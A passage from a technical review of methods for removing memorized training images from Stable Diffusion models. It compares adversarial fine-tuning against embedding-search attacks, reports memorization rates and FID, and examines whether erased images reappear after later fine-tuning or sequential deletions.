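2. Run a 50-round DoRI search for an embedding that makes the current model reproduce the picture. Start from the caption in odd-numbered passes and from random numbers in even-numbered ones.
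3. Train all the weights to respond to that embedding with a surrogate image. In the same update, train on an ordinary picture and its caption.
4. Make three such updates per embedding, then move on to the next memorized picture.
5. Repeat from step 2 for five passes over all the memorized pictures, finding new embeddings each time.

The loss has one term for each kind of picture:

L = ‖ε − N(sₜ, t, e)‖² + ‖ε′ − N(zₜ, t, y)‖²

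Here sₜ is a surrogate image with noise ε mixed in, e is the embedding found by the search, zₜ is an ordinary image with its own noise ε′ and step t, and y is the embedding of that image's caption. After training, an embedding that used to fit one image has to fit several, so different seeds should produce different images.

Fine-tuning needs both the term for ordinary pictures and the term for surrogates. Without ordinary pictures, the FID rose from 14.44 to 30.96 after five passes, a severe loss of image quality. A DoRI search still recovered 98% of the memorized pictures when the surrogates were left out.

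The table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Memorization rate, captions | Memorization rate, DoRI | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.11 | 0.98 | 13.45 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.29 | 0.97 | 16.03 |
| SISS | – | 0.39 | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.02 | 13.61 |

The same settings worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where DoRI recovered 6% of 32 pictures, far fewer than after either pruning method. FID rose slightly, from 15.21 to 16.01. On version 1.4, the method also removed template copies. DoRI recovered a copied foreground for 7% of the template copies, the same share as for pictures the model had never memorized.

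The improved FID on version 1.4 overstates image quality. A network trained on human preferences ranked images from five variants of the model, with 1 as the best rank. The original averaged 2.61, NeMo 2.97 and the fine-tuned model 3.19. Another training pass over 80,000 ordinary pictures improved the fine-tuned model's average to 2.74.

Removing the 112 pictures took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The researchers tried to reduce the computation by training a LoRA add-on instead of all the weights, but DoRI could still recover pictures after 50 passes. They take this as evidence that memorization spreads across the whole network. But the add-on covered most of the network's layers and was limited mainly in how it could change each one, so its failure is weak evidence about where the pictures are stored.

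### A stronger search

The 0.02 rate comes from a search as long as those used in training. When the researchers doubled the search to 100 rounds and started from random embeddings, they recovered 29% of the removed pictures, compared with 8% of the non-memorized pictures in the earlier control. The comparison is rough because the control started from captions, but some of the removed pictures were probably still easier to produce than new ones.

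Training against 100-round searches lowered the 29% rate to 5%, with an FID of 14.36, still slightly better than the original model's. A developer should therefore train against a longer search than the default. Even then, the result covers only known attacks. The fine-tuned model also withstood UnlearnDiffAtk, but that attack had already failed against pruning, so this adds little evidence that the defence is robust.

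### Whether removed pictures return

Users who fine-tune an open model on their own pictures can undo the removal of a concept. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), after ten celebrities were removed from a model, it began to generate them again within 20 steps of unrelated training. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites work by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content for every method they examined.

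How much of an erased concept fine-tuning brings back depends on the erasure method and the kind of fine-tuning. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on four photographs of a dog. With ESD, the success rate of prompts asking for a gun rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth, but only to 6% after LoRA. With UCE, another erasure method, it rose from 8% to 10% after either. Their own method avoids editing the attention heads that fine-tuning hardly changes, and the rate stayed at 6% or less. They say no such method can guarantee protection against a user who trains on the erased concept itself.

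No published experiment seems to have removed individual memorized pictures, fine-tuned the model with DreamBooth or LoRA as users do, and checked whether the pictures came back. Kowalczuk and colleagues come closest. The memorization rate in their test rose from 0.02 to 0.03 after the extra pass over 80,000 ordinary pictures. The small increase is encouraging, but the pass used a very low learning rate and varied pictures, whereas a typical user trains on a handful of pictures at a higher learning rate.

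In another of their experiments, they trained the original model on ordinary pictures alone. The memorization rate for captions fell to 0.06 after ten passes, then climbed back to 0.55 after thirty. DoRI could recover at least 91% of the memorized pictures throughout. If a method only breaks the link between caption and picture, further training on unrelated data might restore that link.

*Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) gives the best evidence that individual pictures can return. Kim, Lee and colleagues removed pictures one after another, as a developer would for a series of deletion requests, and checked whether the earlier ones stayed forgotten. They never trained on a picture again after deleting it. Two of the methods they compared work differently from SISS. EraseDiff trains the model to output random noise for an unwanted picture, and *ReTrack*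 (2025) steers denoising towards similar pictures that the developer wants to keep.

The table shows how many of the initially forgotten pictures scored 0.7 or more again at the end. The first column comes from a small model of celebrity faces, and the other two from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Returned after 300 face deletions | Returned after 30 deletions, Stable Diffusion | Forgotten at the end, Stable Diffusion |
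|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 7.9% | 22.5% | 66.7% |
| EraseDiff | 53.9% | 31.3% | 61.7% |
| ReTrack | 49.8% | 6.9% | 93.3% |
| LASTING | 3.1% | 5.9% | 88.3% |

LASTING is the researchers' own method. Before each weight update, it makes tiny changes to the unwanted picture to find the version whose noise the model predicts best, then applies SISS to that version. Like adversarial fine-tuning, it searches for the input that most easily brings the picture back and trains against it, but it varies the picture instead of the text embedding. The difference between LASTING and ReTrack on Stable Diffusion is too small to matter, since the percentages correspond to about 3 cases out of 51 and 4 out of 58.

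Later deletions show that a removed picture can return after weight updates unrelated to it, though they differ from a user's fine-tuning because they deliberately push the model away from some pictures. Developers who handle deletion requests one by one therefore need to retest every earlier removal after each new one.

### Limiting what further training adds

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can also try to keep it from memorizing the new training pictures. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* uses an object detector to find the main parts of each picture and writes several captions from them. The training program picks one caption at random each time, so no single caption becomes a prompt that reproduces the picture.

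Selective learning, the method of Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, removes the part of each update that would teach the model protected features, then rescales the rest to the length of the original update. This could cause trouble when the general caption and the protected one produce nearly the same update, as they may for a single picture. If the cosine similarity of the two updates is 0.99, only about 14% of the original length remains, so rescaling multiplies the remainder, including any noise in it, by about seven.

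Selective learning also limits only what the model learns from now on, so an update at right angles to the protected features does nothing to remove a picture the original model has already memorized.

### What the developer needs to know and cannot reach

Like pruning, adversarial fine-tuning works only on memorized images that someone has already found. A developer with the training data could search for more before release, but this would take considerable resources. The ordinary training done alongside adversarial fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the undiscovered images, because when used alone, it left nearly all the known ones recoverable.

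A legal question may remain even when removal succeeds. Alberti and colleagues point out that their method uses the unwanted picture during unlearning, which may not comply with the law on copyrighted data. The same concern applies to adversarial fine-tuning, because its searches also use the picture.

A new release does not repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Because LoRA add-ons did not work, the developer has to publish a complete new set of weights instead of a small patch.
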